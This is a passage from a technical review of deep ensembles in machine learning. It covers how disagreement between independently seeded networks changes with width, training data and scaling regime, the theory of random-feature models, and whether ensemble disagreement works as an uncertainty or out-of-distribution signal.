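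Their explanation is that large networks are right and nearly certain about most examples, and such predictions cannot move apart without getting worse. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99 in a two-class problem. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the best predictions they could make 0.2 apart are 1.0 and 0.8, which average 0.9. This would raise both the variance between them and the ensemble's gain over the average member from 0 to 0.02, but it would worsen the ensemble's Brier score from 0.0002 to 0.02. Two members that both started at 0.5 could move to 0.6 and 0.4 without changing their average.

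Abe and colleagues trained ensembles with a reward for disagreement and looked at the examples on which the members disagreed most. An ordinary ensemble classified most of these examples correctly, so the reward did not separate members only on examples that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, where disagreement would do no harm. This was also true of small networks, but they make fewer confident, correct predictions that extra disagreement can spoil.

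Two further experiments support the explanation. Some large networks trained with squared error did benefit from the reward. Their outputs have no upper limit, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Training with label smoothing, which discourages near-certain predictions, also made large classifiers less vulnerable. The problem therefore seems to come from confident classification rather than from size itself.

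*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports a similar failure in small language models that read text one character at a time. Rewarding the members for disagreeing made them disagree more at every model size, but the members also got worse, which cancelled most of the extra gain.

Combining different designs of similar quality can also produce disagreement without making the members worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 mixed ensembles from 31 designs for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. Mixed ensembles generally did a little better than ensembles of a single design whose members were equally good. Choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks gave very similar predictions.

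They then varied the width of a ResNet-18 from one-sixteenth of the standard to four times the standard. As width increased, disagreement rose and then fell, while the ensemble improved throughout. They measured disagreement by the Jensen gap for log loss, which is the absolute gain from averaging. The absolute gain therefore falls in wide networks, but the relative gain could still have held steady.

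### Relative gain in language models

The largest set of measurements by member size comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, which covers several families of openly released models. Loss is log loss per byte of recent web text, in natural logarithms. The ensembles average the members' log probabilities, then rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. In the table, the gain is an estimate for an unlimited number of members, and the percentages of total loss are calculated from the published figures.

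| Family and size | Average member's loss | Gain from ensembling | Gain as share of total loss | Gain as share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0.047 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 3.6% | 14.4% |

The absolute gain from ensembling falls in both families as the members get larger. As a share of total loss, the gain is flat in Pythia and falls in Delphi. As a share of reducible loss, it rises in both. Reducible loss is total loss minus irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would incur because text is not fully predictable.

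The benefit of ensembling is better measured as a share of reducible loss than of total loss, because no ensemble can remove the irreducible part. At 9.7 billion parameters, the assumed irreducible loss makes up about three quarters of the total and hides changes in the reducible part. But nobody knows the irreducible loss exactly. The percentages in the table assume 0.334, the top of an estimated range that starts at 0.260. At 0.260, the share of reducible loss that ensembling removes in Delphi would rise only from 7.6% to 8.7% as the members grow, and if the true value were below about 0.205, the share would fall.

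The fitted trends show the same pattern. In the families whose members differ only in their seed, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the gain by roughly 27% to 37% and the reducible loss by 36% to 51%. The gain falls more slowly partly because disagreement shrinks less with size on tokens that are hard to predict than on easy ones. The larger Delphi models also trained on far more text, so their results combine the effects of size and data. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount, so the rise from 8.1% to 11.7% is cleaner evidence about size, but only up to 405 million parameters.

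These results seem to contradict those of Theisen and colleagues, but the two sets of networks probably differ in how closely they fit their training data. The relative gain from ensembling image classifiers fell after they reached zero training error. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that developers rarely train a language model on the same text more than once, and a model that has seen each passage once is unlikely to fit it exactly. The comparison is also between error rates and log loss, which can change by different proportions.

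If the gain from ensembling depends on how closely members fit their training data, language models that train repeatedly on a small amount of text should behave more like the image classifiers. Baron and colleagues study that case with a formula in which the largest possible gain depends on member size, the amount of text and the number of passes through it, each with its own exponent. Larger members and more passes both make a close fit easier, so an experiment that varies only one of them cannot show which is responsible for a change in the gain.

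## Why would averaging many models give the same predictions as one very wide model?

Averaging many models and widening a single one both reduce the variation caused by random initialization. In random-feature models, whose hidden weights are set randomly and never trained, the two give almost the same predictions, provided that every member fits its training data exactly. The theory also gives a formula for how disagreement between members falls as they grow. It predicts that the relative gain from ensembling shrinks, much as it does in image classifiers large enough to fit all their training data.

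### Random-feature regression

Take N training examples, with inputs x₁ to x_N and numerical labels y₁ to y_N. A random-feature model first turns an input x into D numbers, called features. A common choice is

φⱼ(x) = max(0, ωⱼ · x),

where ωⱼ is a list of random numbers as long as the input. A random draw sets ω₁ to ω_D at the start, and training never changes them. The prediction is

h(x) = (θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_Dφ_D(x)) / √D,

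and training adjusts only the weights θ. This is a network with one hidden layer, and D is its width. The members of an ensemble train on the same examples and differ only in their random draw, which plays the part of the seed.

If D is greater than N, infinitely many choices of weights fit all the labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the *minimum-norm* solution, the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Each step adds only multiples of the training examples' feature lists to the weights, so the weights never gain a component perpendicular to those lists. Such a component would increase the sum of squares without changing the prediction for any training example.

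The minimum-norm prediction depends on the features only through a measure of similarity between inputs:

k̂(x, x′) = (φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φ_D(x)φ_D(x′)) / D.

With a single training example, the prediction is

h(x) = y₁ × k̂(x, x₁) / k̂(x₁, x₁),

so a new input gets the known label, scaled by its similarity to the training input. With N examples, the formula becomes h(x) = k̂(x)ᵀ K̂⁻¹ y. Here k̂(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, the matrix K̂ holds the similarities among the training inputs, and y lists the labels.

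Each similarity is an average over D independent random features, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value k(x, x′) as D grows. The function k is known as a kernel. Putting k in place of k̂ gives the prediction of an infinitely wide model:

h∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

This limit contains no randomness. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) points out that it also has only N unknowns, even though the number of weights is infinite. Two very wide models with different random features therefore give nearly the same predictions, so an ensemble of them has almost no disagreement.

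### Why the average agrees with the wide model

Narrower models can differ a good deal from one another. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss argue in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that the average of infinitely many of them is nevertheless h∞, as long as each has more features than there are training examples. The argument has three steps:

1. Approximate each feature of a new input x by a weighted sum of that feature's values on the training inputs: φⱼ(x) = a₁φⱼ(x₁) + … + a_Nφⱼ(x_N) + r eⱼ. The best coefficients are a = K⁻¹k(x), the same for every feature. The remainder eⱼ has a mean square of 1 and is uncorrelated with the values on the training inputs, and r sets its size.
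2. A model's prediction is linear in its features, so the weighted sum contributes a₁h(x₁) + … + a_Nh(x_N). Every member fits its labels exactly, so this equals a₁y₁ + … + a_Ny_N, which is h∞(x). All members have this part of the prediction in common, whatever their random features.
3. The remainders add an error that differs from member to member. If it is zero on average, the average of infinitely many members is exactly h∞(x).

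A model with fewer features than training examples generally cannot fit every label, so step 2 fails. Averaging infinitely many such models instead acts as a form of regularization. In simulations by Dern and colleagues, the average of such models clearly differed from h∞.

Step 3 holds exactly for Gaussian features, whose values on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. For these features, remainders that are uncorrelated with the training values are also independent of them. Earlier work mostly assumed Gaussian features. Dern and colleagues wanted to cover more realistic features, whose remainders can depend on the training values without being correlated with them. Their proof for this case contains an error. It removes positive denominators from a sum of positive and negative terms and treats the result as an upper bound, though it may not be one.

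A small example shows that lack of correlation is not enough to make the average of many models match one very wide model. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1. Half of all possible features have the value 1 on the training input and 2 on the new input, and the other half have the values 2 and −1. The products of the two values are 2 and −2, so the two inputs have an average similarity of zero, and an infinitely wide model predicts 0. A model with two features predicts 2 if both are of the first kind, −0.5 if both are of the second kind, and 0 if it has one of each. The average over all such models is 0.375.

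The gap shrinks as members widen, generally in proportion to 1/D for a fixed training set, and is about 0.005 with 100 features. The theorem is therefore exact for Gaussian features and a good approximation for others when D is large. Simulations agree with this. With 6 or 12 training examples and 200 features, Dern and colleagues could not distinguish the average remainder from zero. In one of these settings, the average of 10,000 models gave the same curve as the infinitely wide model.

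Many models are also trained with a small ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, so they no longer fit their labels exactly. Dern and colleagues prove that the difference between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model changes at most in proportion to λ, so a small penalty cannot make their predictions differ by much. Earlier work by Jacot and others suggests why. With Gaussian features, the average of members with penalty λ behaves much like an infinitely wide model with a somewhat larger penalty, at most D/(D − N) times λ, where D is the number of features in each member and N is the number of training examples. This limit is 2λ when D is twice N, and 1.1λ when D is eleven times N.

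### Disagreement as distance from the wide model

Variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. If the mean over all random draws is h∞(x), then

disagreement at x = expected value of (h(x) − h∞(x))².

The disagreement among members therefore equals the expected squared change in a member's prediction when its width grows without limit. It also equals the expected squared error removed by this widening, or by averaging infinitely many members. Abe and colleagues had observed something similar in image classifiers, where ensembles and a wider network improved predictions on much the same images. For features that are not Gaussian, the identity is off by the square of the gap described above, which is less than 1% of the disagreement in the example with 100 features.

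Gaussian features allow an exact formula. In step 3, a member's error is r(θ₁e₁ + … + θ_De_D)/√D. The remainders are independent of the weights and have a variance of 1, so the variance of this error is r² times the expected sum of squared weights, divided by D. A standard result on random matrices gives that expected sum as ‖h‖² × D/(D − N − 1). Hence

disagreement = r² × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1).

The quantity ‖h‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of squared weights that an infinitely wide model needs to fit the labels. It is large when similar inputs have very different labels. The other factor is

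r² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x),

which is also the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel k. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random, and its posterior variance is a standard Bayesian measure of how uncertain the function's value at x remains, given the training data.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, with r² = 1 and ‖h‖² = 100. If the labels come from the Gaussian process, ‖h‖² equals the number of training examples on average. The last two columns of the table compare the average of four members with one model that has as many features as all four together.

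| Features per member (D) | Disagreement | Bayesian variance | Variance of the average of four members | Variance of one model with 4D features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.142 |
| 1,101 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.0232 |
| 10,101 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.00248 |

The disagreement falls a hundredfold, but the Bayesian variance stays at 1 because r² depends only on the kernel and the inputs. The two are equal at a width of 201 only because D − N − 1 happens to equal ‖h‖² there.

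The relative gain from ensembling also falls. If the labels come from the Gaussian process, the infinitely wide model has an expected squared error of 1 at this input. A single member's expected error is then 2, 1.1 or 1.01, depending on its width, and averaging infinitely many members removes 50%, 9% or 1% of it. The formula's value grows without limit as D falls towards N + 1, which fits the peak in relative gain that Theisen and colleagues observed in models that could only just fit their training data.

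### More realistic features

With Gaussian features, disagreement is proportional to the Bayesian variance. If r² is twice as large at one input as at another, the disagreement is also twice as large, whatever the width. This proportionality requires the remainders to be independent of the features' values on the training inputs, which they are not in ordinary networks. When inputs have fewer dimensions than there are training examples, the values of a feature max(0, ω · x) on the training inputs can be enough to work out ω, and therefore the feature's value on any new input.

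Dern and colleagues show what can go wrong using a case with one training example and one feature. The feature's value on the training input is equally likely to be small or large, and the small value is three quarters of the large one. Two new inputs, A and B, have the same Bayesian variance. At A the remainder is nonzero only when the training value is small, and at B only when it is large. Fitting the label with a small value takes a larger weight, which magnifies the remainder. The disagreement at A is therefore 16/9, or about 1.8, times the disagreement at B.

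Widening the members does not restore the proportionality. With many features of this kind, the minimum-norm solution weights each one in proportion to its training value, so the large features now get the large weights. The disagreement at B is then 16/9 of the disagreement at A, and the ratio stays close to that value as the width increases further, even though both disagreements shrink towards zero.

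In simulations with 200 features of the form max(0, ω · x) and six training examples, the disagreement and the Bayesian variance also had visibly different shapes across the range of inputs. Dern and colleagues conclude that, for realistic features, disagreement measures the effect of extra width and does not match any conventional measure of uncertainty.

### One model or several of the same total size

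An infinite ensemble is out of reach, so the practical comparison is between M members with D features each and one model with all MD features. Dern and colleagues give a bound on the difference between their predictions, but one term of the bound does not shrink as D grows, so it does not prove that the two converge. With Gaussian features, the variance formula settles the matter. Averaging M members divides their variance by M, which gives

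r² × ‖h‖² / (M(D − N − 1)) for the ensemble, and

r² × ‖h‖² / (MD − N − 1) for the single model.

The ensemble's denominator is smaller because it subtracts N + 1 once for every member, while the single model's denominator subtracts it only once. The single model therefore always has the lower variance. In the table, its variance is 0.142 against the ensemble's 0.25 at a width of 201, but the difference is below 1% at 10,101.

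Ruben and colleagues extend the comparison to models with a ridge penalty and to members with fewer features than training examples. Their starting point is

error = bias² + variance / M,

where the variance is that of a single member over random draws of the features. The bias term is the error of an infinite ensemble trained on the same data. It includes label noise and the effect of having drawn this particular training set, so it is broader than the bias that remains after averaging over all training sets as well.

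Under their "no free lunch" theorem, if the total number of features is fixed and each ensemble uses its best ridge penalty, the error rises with the number of members. The proof starts from an ensemble with any penalty, pools its features into fewer, larger models, and adjusts the penalty to keep the bias term the same. Pooling lowers the variance by more than averaging the smaller models did, so the total error falls, and choosing the best penalty can only lower it further.

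A companion theorem shows that when the total is not fixed, adding members, features or training examples always lowers the error, as long as the penalty is the best one and there is something to learn. Without a well-chosen penalty, more features or more data can increase the error.

How much accuracy an ensemble loses by splitting its features among its members depends on the members' size. If every member has many more features than there are training examples and the penalty is small, the error depends almost entirely on the total number of features. Ruben and colleagues tested this by dividing 1,024 features among different numbers of models trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups. With small training sets, the error rose appreciably only once each member had fewer features than there were training examples. With large training sets, it rose appreciably as soon as the features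 were split at all. One practical advantage of the ensembles was that they came close to their best error over a wider range of penalties.

The theorem depends on an error formula that replaces the real features with Gaussian ones. Other researchers have rigorously justified this replacement for a single model, but not yet for ensembles. The formula did match the simulations well.

The condition about the penalty also matters. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* studies random-feature models that rely on early stopping rather than a tuned penalty. In simulations that began with half as many features as training examples, adding members eventually beat widening a single model up to one feature per example. At that width, a model can only just fit its data and its variance is greatest. The theory predicts that, without label noise, a single model's expected error at that width eventually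 grows with the square root of training time, while the error shared by ensemble members stays bounded. Averaging suppresses the growing part, so ensembles benefit from longer training. This is consistent with the theorem of Ruben and colleagues, because the single model had no tuned penalty and could not grow well past the number of training examples.

### Tests on neural networks

Dern and colleagues also tested their predictions on ordinary networks, in which all layers learn. They trained the networks on 12,000 examples from a standard data set of California house prices. These networks have more weights than training examples once they reach about 80 units per layer.

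The results mostly fit the theory. As members widened towards and past this point, a large ensemble's predictions moved closer to those of a single large network, though less abruptly than in random-feature models. The two also made more strongly correlated errors. With members of 256 units per layer, ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights had about the same error. But these results cover only one small data set and one simple design, and the published figures come from the checkpoint that did best on held-out data, which may not have fit the training labels exactly.

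In one result that did not fit the theory, two large ensembles made much more similar errors than two large single networks did. According to the theory, a single network should vary about as little as an ensemble of the same total size. Dern and colleagues suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate further.

This mismatch suggests that the large networks still disagreed across seeds, keeping some variance that width should have removed. It also makes the equal errors harder to explain. If single large networks vary more than the ensembles but are equally accurate, their average prediction across seeds must be better than the ensembles'. Wang and Wang found the same improvement in wider image classifiers. In a random-feature model that fits its data exactly, widening leaves the average prediction almost unchanged, so the theory can't explain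 this improvement.

### What the models leave out

The theorems cover numerical predictions and squared error, whereas most deep ensembles are classifiers. The average also matches the wide model only if each member fits every training label exactly or nearly so, and most language models probably do not.

The largest omission in random-feature models is that hidden units in real networks learn. Every random-feature model draws its units from the same fixed distribution, and training can only reweight them. A wider model and an ensemble are both larger samples from that distribution, which is the basic reason they give the same predictions.

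This is accurate for some real networks. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that an infinitely wide network, under the standard way of scaling its weights, is equivalent to a linear model with fixed random features. The network's hidden units barely change during training. Ruben and colleagues infer that if a well-regularized deep ensemble beats a single network of the same total size, feature learning must be responsible. The equal-memory comparison by Chirkova and colleagues does not test this cleanly because it did not fix the number of hidden units.

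Allen-Zhu and Li proposed one way that learned features could give ensembles an advantage, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* uses it to explain its own results. Suppose any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, but the best classifier uses all of them. A car, for instance, might be recognizable from its wheels, windows or headlights. A single network tends to learn one of these features and then learns little about the others, because it already fits the training data. Networks trained from different seeds can learn different features, and their average uses them all. In that case, the average predicts better than a single network would, and making the single network wider need not close the gap.

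## Do networks trained from different seeds agree more as they widen?

Wider networks usually agree more, but their disagreement shrinks slowly. In theory, two infinitely wide networks can agree everywhere or still disagree a good deal, depending on how the scale of the weights and the learning rate change with width.

### Two infinite-width limits

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has n units, with values u₁(x) to u_n(x) for an input x. The output is

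f(x) = (w₁u₁(x) + … + w_nu_n(x)) / s,

where the weights w₁ to w_n start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is a scaling factor. Before training, the sum has a typical size of √n, so the choice of s determines how large the untrained network's output is.

*Neural tangent kernel* (NTK) scaling sets s = √n, so the untrained output has the same typical size at every width. To change the output by a given amount, training needs to move each hidden unit by only about 1/√n, because many small changes add up. In the infinite-width limit, individual units stop moving, as in the fixed-feature models of the previous section.

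*Mean-field* scaling, also called *maximal-update* scaling, sets s = n. The untrained output shrinks towards zero as the network widens. Each hidden unit has to move by an amount that does not depend on width, so even an infinitely wide network learns features. The learning rate must rise in proportion to n, or wider networks would train more slowly.

| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
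| Scaling factor s | √n | n |
| Typical size of the untrained output | the same at every width | about 1/√n |
| Movement of each hidden unit in training | about 1/√n | the same at every width |
| Seed variance at infinite width | usually remains | zero |

### What remains of the random start

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a result by Lee and others that gives the exact prediction of a trained network in the NTK limit. The result assumes squared error and training in very small steps until the network fits its data. With a single training input x₁ and label y₁, the prediction is

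f(x) = a y₁ + (f₀(x) − a f₀(x₁)).

Here f₀ is the network's function before training, and a = Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁). The kernel Θ measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another.

The term a y₁ is the same for every seed. The bracket contains what is left of the random starting function after training has corrected it at x₁. It is zero at x₁, where a = 1, and varies with the seed elsewhere. If f₀ has a variance of 1 at both inputs and a covariance of 0.8 between them, and a = 0.5, then the seed variance at x is 1 + 0.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. Widening the network cannot reduce this number, because it is already the variance for an infinitely wide network. The formula for many training examples has the same form.

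Not all infinitely wide networks therefore agree, although people often say they do. Kirsch, for example, writes that networks in the NTK limit reach the same function whatever their random start, but this is true only if the starting function is zero. The random-feature models of the previous section meet that condition because their training starts from zero weights, so their disagreement does vanish with width.

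A designer can meet the condition in an ordinary network by subtracting its starting function from its output. In the NTK limit, subtracting half of the starting function would cut the seed variance to a quarter. Neither change affects the average prediction or the training data, so how much networks disagree in this limit depends partly on an arbitrary choice about how they start.

### Turning seed variance into Bayesian uncertainty

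The variance that survives in the NTK limit does not match the posterior of a Gaussian process, the Bayesian model described in the previous section. In a Gaussian process, one kernel determines both how uncertain the function is without any labels and how far a label at x₁ should move the prediction at x. In a wide network, K, the covariance of the starting function, determines the initial uncertainty, while a different kernel, Θ, determines the effect of training. In the example, a Gaussian process with kernel K would multiply the label by 0.8, whereas training the network multiplies it by 0.5.

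The kernel Θ is the sum of K and a contribution from the layers before the last. He and colleagues therefore add a random function with covariance Θ − K to each member and leave it fixed during training. They build it in three steps:

1. Draw a second set of random starting weights.
2. Set the last layer of this second set to zero.
3. Multiply the second set by the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to its own weights.

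This adds very little computation. In the infinite-width limit, each member is an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. Training only the last layer also produces posterior samples, but the kernel is K and the earlier layers don't learn.

To continue the example, let Θ be 2 for each input with itself and 1 between the two inputs. The three kinds of training then give:

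| Training | Average prediction | Seed variance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.8 y₁ | 0.36 |
| All layers (an ordinary deep ensemble) | 0.5 y₁ | 0.45 |
| All layers, with the added random function | 0.5 y₁ | 1.50 |

He et al. prove that the variances always come in this order, so an ordinary ensemble is more confident than the Bayesian model that makes the same average prediction.

The extra caution helped on some unfamiliar data. On handwritten digits, ensembles of ten corrected networks made about 0.2% more errors than ordinary ensembles. But on a mixture of digits and letters, where every answer to a letter counted as wrong, the corrected ensembles had an error rate more than 15% lower among predictions with at least 60% confidence. They also predicted flight delays better when the test flights came long after the training flights, but slightly worse when there was little or no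 shift. The correction made no clear difference for CIFAR-10 networks given photographs of house numbers. The theory behind it assumes that features do not change during training, which may limit how well it applies to networks that learn features.

### Networks that learn features

With mean-field scaling and a fixed training time, seed variance falls in proportion to 1/n at large widths. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical size come close to this limit. They trained image classifiers and Transformers of many widths, mostly on data the networks saw only once. They compared the networks' overall loss and the raw scores each network gave the correct answer on individual test examples.

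Both converged as width grew. On CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million small images, networks with 128 channels per layer already behaved almost like much wider ones throughout training. On ImageNet, networks needed a width of about 512 to do this, and the match lasted for four passes through heavily altered copies of the photographs. A Transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000. Harder tasks and longer training raised the width at which the networks agreed.

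The convergence depended on the scaling. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, NTK-scaled networks had to be much wider than mean-field networks before their behaviour converged. They also learned more slowly and performed worse as they widened, because their hidden units moved less.

Vyas and colleagues then averaged networks that differed only in their starting weights. Averaging helped narrow networks, but an ensemble of them still did worse than one wide network. It helped wide networks very little. On ImageNet, most of the possible gain came from the first three members. These ensembles leave out the effect of data order, which is probably small. In the character-level models of *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, varying the data order as well as the starting weights raised disagreement by only about 4%.

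Unlike in random-feature models, averaging narrow networks does not match one wide network here, because width also changes the average prediction. Theory puts this change, like the seed variance, at about 1/n. Let e be the error of an infinitely wide network at some input, b/n the shift in the average prediction at width n, and v/n the seed variance. The expected squared error of one network is then

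(e + b/n)² + v/n = e² + (2eb + v)/n + b²/n².

Averaging over seeds removes v/n but leaves 2eb/n, which shrinks at the same rate. The remaining term matters only where the infinitely wide network still makes errors. This may be one reason the ensembles of narrow networks fell further short on ImageNet and Wikipedia text than on the easier CIFAR-5m.

Vyas and colleagues attribute the shift to learning speed. In a simplified model, width barely changed how fast networks learned their fastest and slowest patterns, but more of what a narrow network needed to learn lay in the slow patterns. Averaging a narrow network's predictions over seeds does not make it learn those patterns faster.

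Later in training, after two passes through ImageNet and one through the Wikipedia text, the loss still fell smoothly as width increased, but no longer in proportion to 1/n. Vyas and colleagues also caution that they held training time fixed. Developers usually train larger models for longer, which gives differences between seeds and between widths more time to grow.

### When training data repeat

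Only part of this pattern holds when networks train on repeated data. Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, until their training error was almost zero. Even at the largest widths, the tiny training losses did not converge and still varied between seeds. On test images, however, both the seed variance and the difference from the widest networks still approached zero, so disagreement on the training set is a poor guide to disagreement on new data.

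Noisy labels changed the result on test images too. In a set of 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, seed variance was much larger, and networks of different widths behaved very differently. Some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. The random-feature formula also predicts more disagreement here, because fitting conflicting labels on similar images requires larger weights.

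On ImageNet, the loss curves for different widths of a modern convolutional network stayed close together for about five passes through the data, then separated sharply as the networks began to overfit.

### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch suggests that wide networks agree because each already acts as an ensemble. Kirsch first considers ordinary networks sorted into groups. Each group averages its members' predictions, and the disagreement between these averages serves as the uncertainty estimate. As the groups grow, every average approaches the mean over all possible seeds, so the disagreement shrinks toward zero.

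The disagreement between individual networks does not go away. For any division into groups,

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

Kirsch derives this from the chain rule for mutual information. As the groups grow without limit, the disagreement among all networks and the disagreement within each group approach the same value, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero. The remaining uncertainty is within the groups, and a user who sees only their averages cannot detect it.

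The variance version of the same identity implies that if 24 networks are split at random into S groups of equal size, the share of variance between groups averages exactly (S − 1)/23.

| Groups | Networks in each | Average share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 100% |
| 12 | 2 | 48% |
| 6 | 4 | 22% |
| 2 | 12 | 4% |

Kirsch ran this test with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (Wide-ResNet-28-1s according to the text, ResNet-50s according to a figure caption). As the groups grew, their disagreement about photographs of house numbers fell sharply. Their disagreement also became somewhat less useful for telling these photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch considers this loss of usefulness large enough to erase the advantage of a leading method over a simple baseline.

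That decline could come from the groups getting larger or from there being fewer of them. An estimate based on two group averages is noisier than one based on 24. A separate experiment avoids this problem by always using ten groups. Its networks learned a sine curve from only four points, and disagreement between groups still fell steadily as the groups grew from 1 network to 64. Groups of decision trees behaved the same way, so the effect does not depend on neural networks.

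### Wider networks on handwritten digits

The group experiments did not use wider networks, and their results follow from the law of large numbers. Kirsch tested width directly with ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST digits. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the larger ones scaled both by the same factor. The out-of-distribution data came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Disagreement in the table is mutual information, and the ratio is calculated from the published figures.

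| Width factor | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | Ratio | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 8.9 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 0.847 |
| 64 | 98.6% | 0.0104 | 0.114 | 11.0 | 0.848 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 |

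The detection score is the chance that a random picture of clothing causes more disagreement than a random digit, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. It rose slightly even though disagreement about clothing fell by half, because detection depends only on the order of the disagreement scores, and disagreement fell faster on digits than on clothing. An alarm threshold set on narrow networks would miss more clothing on wide ones, but resetting the threshold for each width avoids this. The entropy of the averaged prediction was a slightly better detector than disagreement at every width.

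Disagreement levels off in these figures, although Kirsch calls its fall a collapse. Between width factors of 32 and 128, disagreement about clothing hardly changed, whereas a 1/n rule would have cut it to a quarter. The NTK limit would produce such a plateau because part of the random starting function survives there. Three widths on one easy data set are too few to establish this, and the networks may not have been close to either limit.

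### Does a wide network contain a hidden ensemble?

According to Kirsch's *implicit ensemble* hypothesis, a wide layer averages over many units much as an ensemble averages over its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, with its uncertainty hidden inside the individual networks.

If so, it should be possible to recover the uncertainty. Kirsch searched for ten smaller networks inside a single trained MNIST network with a width factor of 64. Each used its own selection of rows and columns from the weight matrices, with the original weights left unchanged. The search favored selections that classified the training digits correctly and differed from one another.

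The ten extracted networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks with the same width factor of 64. But those separately trained networks already disagreed little, so the extraction did not restore the higher disagreement found in narrow networks. When both used the entropy of their predictions to detect clothing, the extracted ensemble also did worse than the single network it came from. Kirsch suggests that the selections may have missed some of the original weights. The search also rewarded selections for differing from one another, so it may have created some of the disagreement it was supposed to find.

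A second method needs no search. Many image networks divide a photograph into tiles, compute features for each tile, and average those features just before the final classification. Kirsch removed this averaging from four pretrained ImageNet models and treated the tiles, or groups of tiles, as ensemble members. Kirsch then tested whether disagreement between tiles could identify the photographs that the model would get wrong. The measure was the covariance between the rejection of uncertain photographs and accuracy on the rest, where higher is better.

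| Model | Ordinary entropy | Disagreement between tiles (number of tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.046 | 0.054 (49) |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 0.044 | 0.050 (49) |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.046 | 0.043 (49) |
| MaxViT | 0.043 | 0.037 (256) |

Giving more weight to tiles with higher raw scores brought MaxViT up to 0.043, level with ordinary entropy. The best number of tiles varied between models and measures, and correcting the models' confidence beforehand helped ordinary entropy most. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising. They are also hard to interpret because tiles show different parts of a photograph. If one tile contains a dog and the next only grass, their disagreement is weak evidence of what another training run would have learned.

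Kirsch acknowledges that neither method proves that hidden averaging makes wide networks agree. Two results above count against the simplest form of this hypothesis. First, a layer that sums n units and divides by √n does not average away its random initialization, so a wide layer need not behave like an ensemble. Second, a wide network outperforms an ensemble of narrow networks when both learn features, so it must do more than average narrow networks.

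### Large networks with little data

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the size of the training set as well as the width. They expected large networks trained on few examples to disagree most, since such networks can fit the data in many ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout.

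On MNIST, more data reduced disagreement, as expected, but so did more units. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few examples, where the researchers had expected it to peak. They call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". In a separate experiment with ResNet-18s, disagreement rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand, then began to fall.

The hole made disagreement a misleading warning sign. Large CIFAR-10 networks trained on few images disagreed less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 test images, so using disagreement to detect house numbers worked worse than guessing. Small networks trained on many images had the same problem, but large networks trained on many images detected house numbers well. For a given training set, the larger networks were relatively accurate, so the problem could not be seen from their accuracy.

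Fellaji and Pennerath do not settle on a cause, but the theory of random-feature models suggests one. On CIFAR-10, the training-set size at which disagreement peaked grew with network size. This pattern would appear if disagreement peaked where networks can only just fit their data, which is where Theisen and colleagues found a peak in the relative gain from ensembling. When a model is much larger than it needs to be to fit the data, the random-feature formula predicts that removing examples can lower disagreement. A model with few labels to fit needs only small weights, so all the ensemble members' predictions stay close to zero and therefore close to each other. Real classifiers may agree for a similar reason if they have had so little data or training that their predicted probabilities are still nearly equal across classes.

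This explanation would make the hole less paradoxical, but just as serious for anyone who relies on disagreement. A network trained on a hundred photographs has learned very little about the other classes of images it might be given, and low disagreement among ten such networks is not evidence that they have learned more.

### How fast does disagreement fall?

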